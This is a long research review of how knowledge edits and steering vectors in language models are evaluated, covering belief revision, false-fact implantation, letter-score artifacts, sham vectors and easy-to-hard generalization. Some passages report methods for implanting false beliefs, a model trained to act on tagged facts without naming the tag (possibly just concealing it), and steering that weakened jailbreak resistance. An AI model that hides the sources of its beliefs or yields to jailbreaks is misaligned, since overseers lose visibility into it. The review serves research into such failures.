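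On a standard set of edits to Llama 3 8B, nine editing methods produced the new answer for 95.6–98.4% of the ordinary prompts and 66.9–76.7% of the negated ones. Liu and colleagues conclude that editing mostly ties the subject's name to the new word, regardless of what the rest of the sentence means. But on another of their four datasets, the rate for negated prompts was only 4.2–8.2%. It would also help to run the negated prompts on the unedited model, which might give the same answers, since "is not English" is a natural thing to write about a French speaker.

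Their other test asked models to judge whether the edited statement was true or false. MEMIT scored 93.4% for efficacy on Qwen2.5 7B, but the edited model called only 37.3% of the new statements true. Random guessing would give 50%, so the model still tended to answer from its old facts.

### Consequences without labels

All these tests use edits whose consequences somebody could work out. For RippleEdits, Cohen and colleagues wrote rules by hand for which facts depend on which, and filled in the answers from Wikidata. They suggest that changing Lionel Messi's team also changes his country of residence. This is likely, but footballers sometimes live across a border from their club. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it's unclear how to determine automatically which facts an edit should affect.

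Hase and colleagues argue that the problem goes beyond a shortage of labels, because editing a model's knowledge is a case of belief revision. Philosophers have not settled how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it learns something new, and the right change depends partly on what the agent already believes.

Hase and colleagues use the raven paradox to show that two agents can draw different conclusions from the same fact and both be rational. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven", so a green apple is evidence that all ravens are black. The apple settles the matter if you have already seen every other object in the world and all the ravens were black, but it is almost no evidence if billions of objects remain. An evaluator who finds an edited model's conclusion strange would therefore have to check the model's background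 beliefs before calling it a mistake, and Hase and colleagues know of no editing research that has done so.

Other edits leave several possibilities open. If an edit makes Obama and Trudeau compatriots, they could both be American or both be Canadian. The philosopher David Lewis proposed choosing the possible world most similar to the actual one, but that doesn't clearly favour either country. More ordinary edits have the same problem, including most that only deny a fact. For example, an edit that denies that the British Prime Minister lives at 10 Downing Street doesn't specify where the Prime Minister lives instead.

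Many consequences are also only probable. Hase and colleagues imagine that scientists discover a new species and someone edits a model to include the fact that it is a vertebrate. This should change the model's estimate of how likely the animal is to be venomous, but most people don't know enough to say by how much, and experts could reasonably disagree. If half the experts said 5% and the other half 60%, averaging their answers would give a label of 32.5%, which none of them believed.

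Scoring an edit only on consequences that follow with certainty would exclude much of what people use knowledge for. Someone who learns that a friend has moved to Paris will expect the friend to need French, although this doesn't follow logically. A model that could repeat the edited fact but never made such inferences would have learned little about the new situation.

Even with agreed labels, a failed test wouldn't show what went wrong. The editing method may be at fault, or the model may not have had consistent beliefs to begin with. Or the model may imitate many different authors, and the edit may have affected only some of them.

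### An artificial world with exact answers

Hase and colleagues address this by building a world in which every probability is known. They took people, places and relations from Wikidata and specified which facts depend on which, so that, for example, where someone studied affects their likely job. From this they generated a corpus of 204 million tokens, including some deliberately inconsistent sentences, and trained an 83-million-parameter model on it from scratch. The model memorised more than 90% of the 100,000 underlying facts.

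They then calculated what an ideal reasoner would believe after reading the same corpus. It starts with one imaginary observation of every possible answer and adds the real ones. If the corpus states answer o for a given subject and relation nₒ times, then

p(o) = (1 + nₒ) / Σ(1 + nⱼ)

where the sum runs over all possible answers j. An edit counts as further observations of the new answer, either 1,000 of them or just enough to raise its probability to 95%. For a fact that depends on the edited one, the reasoner averages over the possibilities:

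p(job) = Σ p(job | school) × p(school)

In one test, the edit changed where Grace Stone Coates had studied. Suppose, for illustration, that the new university now has a probability of 95% and the old one 5%, and that 60% of the new university's graduates are politicians, compared with 10% of the old one's. Coates should then be a politician with probability 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 57.5%, so the formula gives an exact label even though the consequence is only probable.

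The edited model gave the new answer on the edited prompt every time. But on dependent questions where the edit should have changed the most likely answer, Hase and colleagues found that the model's accuracy fell from 97% before the edit to 1% after it. That is what would happen if the model learned a person's new university but kept their old job. On average, its probabilities for these dependent facts were off by 0.59, compared with 0.34 before the edit. Facts about other people barely changed, so the usual three scores would have looked excellent.

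This result comes from one editing method, a small fine-tuning update, on a very small model. The model was also bad at logic before the edit. When it judged whether a sentence was true, for example, its probabilities were inconsistent by 0.38 on average before the edit and 0.53 after. Hase and colleagues accept that a larger model might do better.

The testbed has exact answers only because the researchers decided which facts depend on each other and how much evidence an edit represents. They note that other choices would have been reasonable: their ideal reasoner treats Harvard and Yale separately, but a different one might expect graduates of both to have similar jobs. For a model trained on the internet, nobody knows all the dependencies or agrees on the starting assumptions. The testbed can therefore help people choose between editing methods by showing that a method fails even when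 the right answer is fully specified. It can't be used to determine what a real model should believe about Obama and Trudeau, or to confirm that a particular edit to that model worked.

### How deeply an implanted fact is held

Another approach is to write down the consequences along with the fact. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes each false fact in several paragraphs, called a universe context. For instance, if gravity followed an inverse cube law, the length of the year might change, or something else might keep it the same. The writer of the universe context can specify which. This gives the evaluator a definite consequence to test, though it doesn't establish which consequence is right.

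One study compared three methods of implanting 24 false facts, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. The first put the fact in a persuasive prompt. The second used AlphaEdit, a recent relative of ROME. The third, synthetic document finetuning, trained the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as articles and textbook passages, that treat the fact as true, mixed with ordinary web text.

The tests covered more than recall. A model given the false fact that cakes bake at 450°F should use that temperature when it writes code for a smart oven, and allow for hotter ovens when it estimates a bakery's maintenance budget. It should also keep asserting the false fact when another model argues against it. AlphaEdit did poorly on all of these tests. Prompted models used the false fact in related tasks but often dropped it when challenged, while models trained on synthetic documents usually kept it. Letting the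 models reason for longer made little difference.

The exceptions were mostly facts that contradict basic knowledge. The model trained on inverse-cube gravity used the false law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it. A tester who tried only one of these tasks would have reached a confident conclusion about what the model believed that the other task would have contradicted.

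Slocum and colleagues also trained probes, simple classifiers that read the model's activations, to tell true statements from false ones. The probes classified most implanted facts as true, including those that came only from a prompt, so a belief could pass this test even if the model gave it up when someone argued against it. In a harder test on a smaller model, they trained probes to tell implanted falsehoods from real knowledge. These probes detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones implanted through synthetic documents. Detection doesn't prove that the model disbelieves a falsehood, because the synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary text did, and a probe could be detecting that difference.

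A good test result means less once researchers train on the test. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained one model to believe any fact placed in a special tag in its prompt. Their belief rate is the share of replies that act on the fact without mentioning the tag. On simple questions about facts left out of training, the rate rose from 0.09 for the original Qwen3 8B to 0.86 after training on 10,000 other facts. When a user pushed back, the belief was weaker than in models trained on documents about that one fact.

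They then rewarded the model for acting on the fact and never naming the tag as its source, even in its reasoning. The belief rate rose further, but they warn that the model may only have learned to stop mentioning the tag. As a check that wasn't part of the reward, they looked for words such as "false" and "wrong" in a readout of the model's activations. These words were about as rare as when a model recalled a true fact, which suggests that the model wasn't privately rejecting the claim. For facts about the model's own situation, they measured only behaviour and don't claim that the model believed them, because it might just have been going along with the prompt.

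## How steering is scored, and what the scores leave out

Unlike an edit, a steering vector usually targets a tendency, such as flattery, so its builder has to choose a measurable proxy. Researchers have used the probability of an answer letter, grades for free text, the likelihood of prepared replies, and combinations of several grades, but a steered model can score well on any of these even when the steering has failed.

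### The probability of an answer letter

The simplest score uses two-option questions on which one letter matches the target behaviour. Panickssery and colleagues compared the average probability of that letter with and without the vector. Tan and colleagues use logits instead, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities:

m = logit(matching letter) − logit(other letter)

The steering effect is the change in m. They measured m at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, fitted a straight line, and called its slope steerability.

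Since m is the logarithm of the odds between the two letters, an effect of 3 multiplies those odds by about 20. This raises the probability of the matching letter to 95% if it started at 50%, but only to 2% if it started at 0.1%. A vector can therefore score high on questions where the model still gives its old answer almost every time.

A change in which letter the model chooses may also disappear when the options are removed. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, steered a Llama 2 model to be more willing to accept changes to itself, then asked whether it would authorise a change to a more formal tone. It chose "Yes, I authorize this change" when given lettered options, but without them it replied that it couldn't change its tone without proper authorisation. The letter score would count the first reply as a success,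 although the vector had failed in ordinary conversation.

The vector may even push the model towards a letter rather than an opinion. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, built vectors from questions about whether an action is taboo (A), normal (B) or expected (C) in a given setting. They kept each vector fixed and reassigned the letters. With the original letters, steering moved the log-probability gap between the target and its opposite by 4.63, averaged over four models. When A meant expected, B taboo and C normal, the gap between the old letters still moved by 3.00, but the gap between the intended meanings moved by −0.33. A component with 15.4% of the vector's squared length produced 96.3% of the letter effect.

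Gao and colleagues built each vector using a fixed assignment of letters to answers, which can cause this problem. On one of their two other tasks, though, the vectors mostly followed the answers' meaning rather than their letters. Assigning the letters at random should keep them out of the average difference, but when Tan and colleagues did this, some behaviours were still easier to steer when the matching answer was A, and others when it was B.

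### Grades for free text

Grading free text avoids the dependence on letters. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, steered three models to mention a given thing, adopt a style, refuse, or talk nonsense. A reply counted as a success only if a model judge rated it as both showing the target behaviour and readable. Steering vectors built from the last token of a prompt requesting the behaviour succeeded 47.6% of the time on average, while vectors averaged over answers that displayed it succeeded 19.8% of the time.

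Suppose a user favours research plan A and the steered model replies, "I'm not convinced. Plan B has better controls and is more likely to work." A judge asked only whether replies are readable and avoid siding with the user would pass this one, even if plan A is better and plan B has no controls. This problem is separate from the mistakes that model judges make, because it can occur even when the judge follows its instructions perfectly.

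A single reply is also weak evidence of what else the model might have written. Pres and colleagues applied a vector for short-sightedness and asked the model to choose between a new car now and a better one in a year. The reply described the model as farsighted and picked the later car, so the vector appeared to have failed. But at the point where the reply stated a preference, "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 0.39. Another sample could easily have picked the immediate car, and a judge would have recorded a success.

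### The likelihood of prepared replies

Pres and colleagues therefore proposed measuring likelihoods directly. For each behaviour, they took 50 open-ended prompts and had GPT-4 write one reply to each that matched the behaviour and one that showed the opposite. The steered and unsteered models then assigned a log-likelihood to every reply. One part of the score is how much the matching replies gained on average from steering, and the other is how much the opposite replies lost. To avoid giving credit for preferences the model already had, Pres and colleagues focused on the matching replies that the unsteered model found least likely and the opposite replies it found most likely.

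On the hardest quarter of cases, a method for increasing truthfulness scored 0.08 on both parts. The sycophancy vector scored 0.01 on both, so it had almost no effect. The short-sightedness vector scored −0.02 and 0.05. It made short-sighted replies less likely, although it was supposed to encourage them, and it reduced the likelihood of far-sighted replies even more. Measuring only the difference between the two kinds of reply would therefore show an improvement of 0.03.

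This score has the same weakness as teacher forcing in tests of edits, because the model doesn't write anything. Suppose a vector makes the word "now" more likely everywhere. The prepared reply "I'd take the car now" would become more likely, but the steered model might answer "now now now" when generating its own reply.

### Combining concept, instruction and fluency

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tried to catch such failures by combining three grades. A model judge rates each reply from 0 to 2 for how well it includes the target concept (c), how well it relates to the instruction (i) and how fluent it is (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

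S = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

with S = 0 if any grade is 0. A reply with grades of 2, 2 and 0 thus scores 0, where an ordinary average would give it 1.33. "Now now now" would fail on fluency.

None of the three grades measures whether the reply is true. Suppose the concept is the Golden Gate Bridge and someone asks how to cook spaghetti. The reply "Boil it for forty minutes, about as long as a stroll across the Golden Gate Bridge" could get full marks on all three, even though forty minutes is far too long to boil spaghetti.

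Wu and colleagues compared methods on 500 concepts, using two Gemma 2 models. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894 on average. A steering vector made from the difference between two averages scored 0.239, and the best steering method, which learns to detect and produce the concept together, scored 0.543. A linear probe was almost the best method for recognising concepts in text (AUROC 0.940), but steering with its direction scored only 0.098.

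### Averages that hide reversals

These scores are usually averages over many questions, so they can hide failures on individual inputs. If a vector raises m by 3 on 70% of inputs and lowers it by 2 on the other 30%, the average effect is still +1.5. Tan and colleagues examined individual inputs on 40 datasets and called an input anti-steerable if the vector had the opposite of the intended effect on it. On several datasets, almost half the inputs were anti-steerable. Datasets that were easy to steer in a Llama 2 model also tended to be easy to steer in a Qwen model (rank correlation 0.77), which suggests that the difficulty comes largely from the behaviour or the questions used to represent it.

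Braun and colleagues, who found reversals on about a third of inputs, built each vector from 250 examples and tested it on 500 others. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun's 2025 master's thesis, reports that 29% to 43% of inputs were anti-steerable, meaning the vector pushed them the wrong way, for all seven ways of writing the training prompts. The share was 9.5–22.5% for the six most steerable behaviours, with average effects of 2.12–3.15, and around half for the six least steerable, where some average effects were negative. A random vector is about as likely to push an input one way as the other, so on this measure the vectors for those last six behaviours were no better than random ones.

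The training prompt made little difference to which behaviours were steerable. But on individual questions, the effects of vectors built from different prompts were only loosely, and sometimes negatively, correlated. A developer therefore can't assume that two vectors for the same behaviour will reverse the same inputs.

### What predicts a reliable vector

Braun found two properties of the training activations that predict how reliable steering is. One is how closely the activation differences from individual training questions align with their average, which is the steering vector. The closer the alignment, the larger the steering effect and the fewer the reversals.

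The other is how well the vector separates the two groups of activations. Braun projected every activation onto the line through the two group averages and calculated

d′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √(½(var₊ + var₋))

where the plus and minus signs stand for matching and non-matching answers. A large d′ means that the gap between the groups is large compared with the spread within them. Behaviours with a larger d′ were also easier to steer.

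Developers can compute both measures before applying the vector to a research plan, which makes them attractive when the hard cases have no labels. However, the measures only predict how far the vector will move the letter score. They can also be misleading when developers compare different kinds of training prompt. Adding instructions for and against the behaviour made the individual differences agree much more, but it didn't make the vectors clearly better. The agreement may have increased because every pair then contained the same contrast between instructions.

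*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship between the separation of positive and negative activations and steering quality across 50 behaviours. It measured only the size of the separation, while d′ also accounts for the spread of the activations, so this finding may be compatible with the d′ result. Even so, a good d′ value doesn't replace testing the vector.

### Three kinds of specificity

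A steering vector can move every input in the right direction and still damage something else. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) divides specificity into three kinds. General specificity means fluency and unrelated abilities survive. Control specificity means closely related behaviour survives, and robust specificity means it also survives under unusual or hostile conditions.

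Goyal and Daumé tested the distinction on needless refusals. Models trained to refuse dangerous requests sometimes also refuse harmless ones, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. The related behaviour to preserve is refusing dangerous requests. The hostile condition is a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards. The test combined 25 jailbreaks with 100 harmful requests, and a separate model scored the safety of the replies.

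They tried five steering methods on four models. The table gives the results for vectors made from a difference of averages, with refusals of harmful requests included among the training examples to protect that behaviour. Each cell has the value before and after steering, calculated from the baselines and changes that Goyal and Daumé report:

| Model | Compliance with harmless requests | Safety on harmful requests | Safety on harmful requests with a jailbreak |
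|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 → 0.92 | 0.97 → 0.93 | 0.55 → 0.27 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.84 → 0.94 | 0.88 → 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.44 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.95 → 0.87 | 0.92 → 0.77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.63 → 0.81 | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

Safety on plain harmful requests mostly held up, although it fell by 8 points for the smaller Llama model. General knowledge, arithmetic and fluency mostly held up too. The clearest exception was with a different method, which cut Qwen's score on the general-knowledge test MMLU by 29 points. But safety against jailbreaks fell for every method on every model.

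Goyal and Daumé's suggested explanation is that harmful requests with a jailbreak attached produce activations close to those of harmless requests, so a vector that encourages compliance with harmless requests also encourages compliance with disguised harmful ones. The way they chose the steering strength may also have contributed. They picked the strength that gave the largest gap between compliance with harmless and with plain harmful requests on a validation set, which protected ordinary refusals but didn't account for jailbreaks. They note that tuning on known jailbreaks might not protect against new ones.

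A second experiment, in which models answered from a supplied document, had a similar result. Steering made models more likely to follow a document that contradicted their memory, and they could still answer from memory when there was no document. But irrelevant text also misled them more easily.

Few evaluations would have found either problem. Goyal and Daumé reviewed 12 earlier methods and benchmarks, and none tested robust specificity. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) describes newer benchmarks that cover safety side effects, changing conditions or 32 languages, but concludes that each covers only part of what matters.

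Buchan's vector against siding with mistaken users weakened the related behaviour, agreeing with users who are right. Robust specificity might mean that the model still agrees with these users when they are rude or insistent. General abilities are easy to test with existing benchmarks, but on research plans the developer can't measure the related behaviour directly, because nobody knows which users are right.

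### Sham vectors

Adding any large vector to a model's activations is likely to change its answers. To attribute a change to the intended direction, the developer needs a control intervention of similar size with no intended effect, usually adding a random vector of equal length.

*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) shows why comparing with no steering isn't enough. It steered an OLMo model towards or away from social events in stories. At one strong setting, a random vector reduced such events by 7.8 percentage points compared with no steering. The vector meant to discourage them reduced them by about 33 points, 24.9 more than the random one. Without the random vector, a developer would have credited all 33 points to the intended direction. The paper tested only one random vector, and others might have had different effects.

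A random vector may also be too weak a baseline. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) steered two models with vectors for particular tasks and compared them with other vectors of equal length. In Llama, the right vector had an effect of 0.824, and none of the four alternatives exceeded 0.085. In Qwen, the right vector beat a random one, 0.544 to 0.175, but three other structured vectors scored between 0.612 and 0.665, so the effect wasn't specific to the task.

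*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compared real steering vectors with three kinds of sham vector at 109 combinations of settings, all fixed before the test. One kind matched the real vector's length, another was made from the same training examples with shuffled labels, and the third matched how much the real vector disturbed answers to unrelated prompts. The real vectors moved behaviour in the intended direction by 0.124 on average, while all three kinds of sham stayed near zero. This is good evidence that a vector's direction matters, but it doesn't show that the direction corresponds to the intended behaviour alone.

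Shuffling labels can produce sham vectors that still contain the target direction. If the training differences all point the same way, reversing some of them at random and averaging gives a vector along the original line. Rescaled to equal length, it is either the real vector or its exact opposite. Over many shuffles, the effects of the two cancel, so the average is near zero even though every sham was active. Real differences agree less perfectly, but the developer should look at the spread of the sham results as well as their average. *SteerCheck* (2026) measures how much of the target direction these shams retain.

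Sham interventions, such as steering with random vectors, are particularly useful when there is no ground truth because they don't need labels. Suppose a steering vector changes 20% of a model's answers about research plans, and random vectors of equal length change 15%. Much of the steering vector's effect is then probably general disruption that any vector of that length would cause. If the random vectors change only 1%, the steering vector's direction clearly matters, but the developer still doesn't know what share of the changed answers went from wrong to right.

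### Choosing a strength and a baseline

Results at a single strength can make steering look better or worse than it is. Wu and colleagues found that stronger steering always made replies less relevant to the instruction. In later layers it generally kept raising the concept score, while in earlier layers the score rose and then fell. If developers report results across the whole range of strengths, readers can see how much relevance is lost for each gain in the concept score.

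Testing many strengths and reporting only the best one also tends to inflate the reported score. A success rate measured on 100 questions has a standard error of up to 5 points. If 14 strengths all have a true success rate of 50% and their errors are independent, the best one will score about 58.5% on average by luck. In practice, developers usually test all the strengths on the same questions, so the errors are correlated and the inflation is smaller.

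Ye and colleagues report the best score over a grid of layers and strengths. They searched the same way for every source of activations, so their comparison between sources is reasonable, but the success rates are probably too high. Wu and colleagues avoided this inflation by choosing the strength for each concept on five instructions and testing it on five others. The data used to choose the strength should also resemble the cases that matter, because a strength that works well on school arithmetic may be too weak or too strong for research plans.

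Finally, the developer should check whether a written instruction would have worked as well. In the comparison by Wu and colleagues, prompting beat every steering method on average, so a vector that only beats the unsteered model may have no practical advantage over a prompt. A vector that does slightly worse than a prompt on ordinary questions might still be worth having if the developer has reason to think the model will ignore the instruction or treat it as a sign that it is being tested.

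## Testing on easier cases with known answers

None of the scores above measures whether steering makes a model's advice on research plans more accurate, so a developer might test the steering on questions with known answers. Suppose the vector is meant to stop the model from siding with mistaken users, and the developer tests it on arithmetic problems that weren't used to build it. The steered model stops accepting wrong answers and still accepts right ones. The developer concludes that because the vector fixed the easy cases, it probably fixed the hard ones too.

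### The premise behind the inference

This inference holds only if the same computation inside the model leads it to agree with the user in both kinds of case.

On arithmetic, the model may compute that 18 − 12 is 6, and a later step may replace this with the user's answer of 5. A vector that weakens the later step leaves the correct answer in place. On research plans, the model may have no good answer of its own and agree because the user's opinion is the best evidence it has. Weakening the influence of that opinion would then leave the model guessing. The way researchers build easy test sets makes this difference between easy and hard cases more likely. For example, Vennemeyer and colleagues kept only questions that the model could already answer, so it always had a correct answer of its own.

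A badly balanced test set can hide a different mismatch. Suppose the vector makes the model always contradict users, and every question has two options. The steered model scores 100% on an easy set where every user is wrong, but if users are right about 60% of research plans, it is right about only 40% of them. An easy set in which half the users are right would reveal the problem, because the model would score 50%. But balancing the set doesn't help with the first mismatch, where the model has no other basis for an answer.

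More questions of the same kind won't confirm the premise either. In the interview with Filan, Hase said that tests often fail to reveal the reasoning behind a model's answers, which we would need to know to expect the model to do well beyond the tests. The developer can still look for indirect evidence, such as how often improvements on easy questions have carried over to hard ones.

### How far training on easy questions carries over

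Some of the most encouraging evidence comes from training. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, compared models' accuracy on hard questions after training on easy questions, on hard questions or on none. Their main measure is the share of the benefit of hard training that easy training provides:

supervision gap recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none)

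If a model answers 50% of hard questions correctly without training, 60% after training on hard questions and 58% after training on easy ones, then training on easy questions gives 80% of the improvement that training on hard questions does.

The experiments used school and college science questions, trivia questions that require several facts, and math word problems. "Training" included putting about ten solved examples in the prompt, fitting a linear classifier to the model's activations, and adjusting a small set of added weights. Models usually recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap. Easy questions also tend to have more reliable labels. When 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong, training on easy questions worked at least as well for college science as training on hard ones.

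The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty between the example questions and the test questions grew. A Llama 2 model recovered 74% of the gap on college science questions when its prompt contained 8th-grade examples, and 57% when it contained 3rd-grade examples.

Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples draw out knowledge the model already has, perhaps by leading it to use an internal representation of truth that is the same for easy and hard questions. That would be close to the premise the developer needs. They also tested trivially simple examples in the same format and got different results, so the easy examples weren't only teaching the answer format.

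However, because the measure is a ratio, it can be high even when accuracy has barely improved. If accuracy is 50% without training, 52% after hard training and 51.6% after easy training, the model has again recovered 80% of the gap, but the gain is only 1.6 points. The hard questions were also ones that people had managed to label reliably. Hase and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to questions such as unsolved scientific problems, where almost no amount of human effort would produce accurate labels.

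Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, used a finer scale of difficulty and got less encouraging results. They measured difficulty with item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of students from the same set of marked answers. Their students were language models, between 4,354 and 5,870 for each of six datasets, whose results were available on a public leaderboard. In the version they used, a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability

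P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

The probability is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 88% when ability is 2 units higher, and 12% when it is 2 units lower. The method finds the values of θ and β that best explain all the marks. Accuracy also fell steadily with difficulty for newer models that weren't used in the estimates, so the scale wasn't specific to the original group.

Researchers sorted each dataset by difficulty into ten equal bins, trained a model on one bin at a time and tested it on the other nine. The largest gains were usually in neighbouring bins, and they shrank as the difference in difficulty grew. For example, a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters, trained on the easiest tenth of MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, improved on nearby bins but much less on the harder half. On bins far from the training bin, accuracy was sometimes lower than before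 this training. The pattern was similar across seven models but varied between datasets. Training made almost no difference on school science questions, while on word problems the gains carried over to other bins moderately well for Qwen models but hardly at all for Llama models.

Hase and colleagues compared training on easy examples with training on hard ones, while Kordi and colleagues measured how much a model improves over no training, so they could both be right about a dataset on which no training helps much. The choice of models may also matter. Hase and colleagues mainly used a model without chat training, which had more to gain from examples of how to answer questions, while Kordi and colleagues used models that could already follow instructions. Kordi and colleagues attribute the different results partly to how difficulty was defined, since earlier studies mostly relied on human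 measures. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because Hase and colleagues also tried one model-based measure and got similar results.

### Hard for people, hard for models

A question can be difficult for people but easy for a model. Kordi and colleagues compared their scores for model difficulty with human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps. They used rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the questions in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The highest correlation was 0.56, for answer length on a set of competition mathematics problems, followed by 0.49, for the number of steps in school word problems. But the correlation was −0.08 for the number of steps on the competition problems and −0.28 for answer length on MMLU-Pro.

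Different things are difficult for people and for models. A college biology question is hard for someone who hasn't studied biology, but a model's training data may contain the answer many times. Counting is easy for people but often hard for models, partly because they process text in tokens rather than letters. Hase and colleagues also found low correlations between different human measures of difficulty, and recommend testing with several.

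This makes it harder to decide which cases are "easier" than research plans. The developer calls research plans hard because people can't label them, but whether the vector works may depend more on how hard a case is for the model. Item response theory can't estimate that difficulty for research plans, because it requires knowing which answers are correct.

Evaluators may be able to estimate a problem's difficulty from the model's activations. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained probes on 60 models to predict problem difficulty. For competition mathematics, where difficulty was based on how often people succeeded, the best probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the true scores. For school word problems, where difficulty was based on how often language models succeeded, the best correlation was 0.58. The activations therefore seemed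 to contain more information about how hard problems are for people than for models, although the two sets of problems also differ in other ways.

A probe like this doesn't need the answer to the question it rates, so the developer could apply it to research plans. But Lugoloobi and Russell trained and tested each probe on problems from the same source. A probe trained on competition mathematics might respond to long formulas, and formula length would be a poor measure of how hard it is to choose between research plans.

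### From training to edits and steering

Hase and colleagues and Kordi and colleagues both studied training, and neither group tested an edit or a steering vector. They found that improvement on easy questions can carry over to hard ones, but that the effect varies between datasets and usually weakens as the gap in difficulty grows. We can't tell from their results how far any particular intervention will carry over. Success on easy cases is therefore a reason to test an edit or steering vector on harder ones, but it can't replace those tests.

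The three methods can also fail for different reasons. Training can teach a model habits that work only on the training questions. A steering vector adds the same direction to the activations for every question, but later layers may respond to it differently when the question is hard. An edit such as ROME changes what one layer returns for a particular activation pattern, so it affects a hard question only if that question produces a similar pattern at that layer. The edited models that could repeat a new fact but not answer multi-step questions about it succeeded on easy cases and failed on harder ones.

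How well easier cases can test steering depends heavily on whether a direction has the same meaning across questions, and some evidence suggests that it can. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) reports that, in the two larger Llama 2 models, probes trained to recognise true statements about which of two numbers is larger were more than 95% accurate on statements about Spanish–English translation. In *Steering When Necessary* (2025), vectors built to make a Llama 2 model more truthful on one set of questions also improved its results on two sets of general-knowledge questions. But neither paper's result compares easy questions with hard ones, because the new questions covered different subjects and weren't known to be harder.

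Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, kept the subject fixed and made the task harder. They trained probes on a Llama 3.1 model to distinguish true statements about cities from false ones. One statement was "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", and a harder version listed five cities. A probe trained on two-city statements had an AUROC of 0.57 on five-city statements, close to guessing, while a probe trained on five-city statements reached 0.82. The model's activations therefore contained information about whether the harder statements were true, but the direction learned from the easier statements didn't capture it.

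The model could solve the easy task without counting. To confirm that exactly two out of two cities are in France, it only has to check that each one is. This shortcut doesn't work with five cities. Both versions look like counting to a test designer, but the model seems to have solved them in different ways. Poulis and colleagues note that the harder statements were also longer, which may explain part of the difference.

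They also found an even clearer failure in some early layers, where a probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect on new statements of the same kind. On negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", it ranked nearly all the false ones above the true ones. The problem disappeared in middle layers. A developer who tested only plain statements would not have known which layers were safe to use. These experiments used probes rather than steering, and Wu and colleagues found that a direction that is good for reading a property can be poor for steering it.

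Results on easier cases may not carry over to the target questions, even when both require the same procedure. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) gave models planning problems, such as finding the shortest time needed to finish a recipe when some steps can happen at once. They wrote each problem in ordinary language, as a graph of steps and as code. Models trained on graphs or code became good at those versions but did not reliably improve on the same problems in ordinary language. This held for several training methods and three model families.

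Some practice with the target format made a large difference. A small Qwen model trained first on graphs and then on ordinary language solved 78.2% of the ordinary-language problems, compared with 69.8% for one trained for the same number of steps on ordinary language alone. These results concern training, but they give the developer a reason to write the easy cases in the same format as the research plans, with a user who describes two options in a paragraph and says which one is better.

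### Steering effects by difficulty

Lugoloobi and Russell also steered a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, along the direction their probe used to read difficulty, while the model solved problems from a standard test. They varied the steering strength from −3 (towards easy) to +3 (towards hard) and measured the effects at different levels of difficulty.

Steering towards "easy" improved accuracy at every difficulty level. Steering towards "hard" reduced accuracy mainly on medium and hard problems, although a strength of +1 improved accuracy on the hard ones. Testing the "hard" direction only on easy problems would have missed most of the loss in accuracy.

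Steering towards easy may have produced its consistent gains partly by preventing broken replies, which would help at any level of difficulty. In one example, the unsteered model repeated a fragment of a word until it ran out of space, while the steered model wrote some code and answered correctly. Across most questions, the steered replies were shorter and contained more code. A vector against siding with mistaken users targets a more specific behaviour, so we can't assume that its effect would be equally consistent. Lugoloobi and Russell steered only one model, and they warn that its response may not be typical.

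Another experiment, in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, divided questions by whether the model already preferred the correct answer. The vectors came only from questions where it did, 100 from a test of social bias and 300 from a test of safety knowledge. They were meant to promote correct answers, but they favoured whichever answer the model already preferred.

If "easy" means the model already prefers the right answer, these vectors would pass a test on held-out easy cases but make the model favour its wrong answers even more on hard ones. The experiment measured how the probabilities of the two answers shifted, not how often the final answer changed, so it doesn't show whether accuracy fell.

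Probes in the same work show how such a mistake could go unnoticed. Some were trained only on pairs of wrong answers, to identify which of the two the model gave a higher probability. On new science questions, the probe for one Qwen model still picked the correct answer 78% of the time. The model usually gave the correct answer a higher probability, so a good score on questions like these doesn't show that a direction represents correctness.

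### What tidy easy cases leave out

Hard cases also tend to be messier than easy ones. Canavan and colleagues tested whether methods for getting truthful answers from a model could cope with salient features, unbalanced data and questions with no answer. Some of the methods used no labels, such as contrast-consistent search, which looks for a direction along which a statement and its opposite get opposite scores. They also tested a probe trained on easy labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, as well as combinations of methods. None of these was a steering intervention, but the probe and a steering intervention tested on easy cases both depend on a direction keeping its meaning on hard cases.

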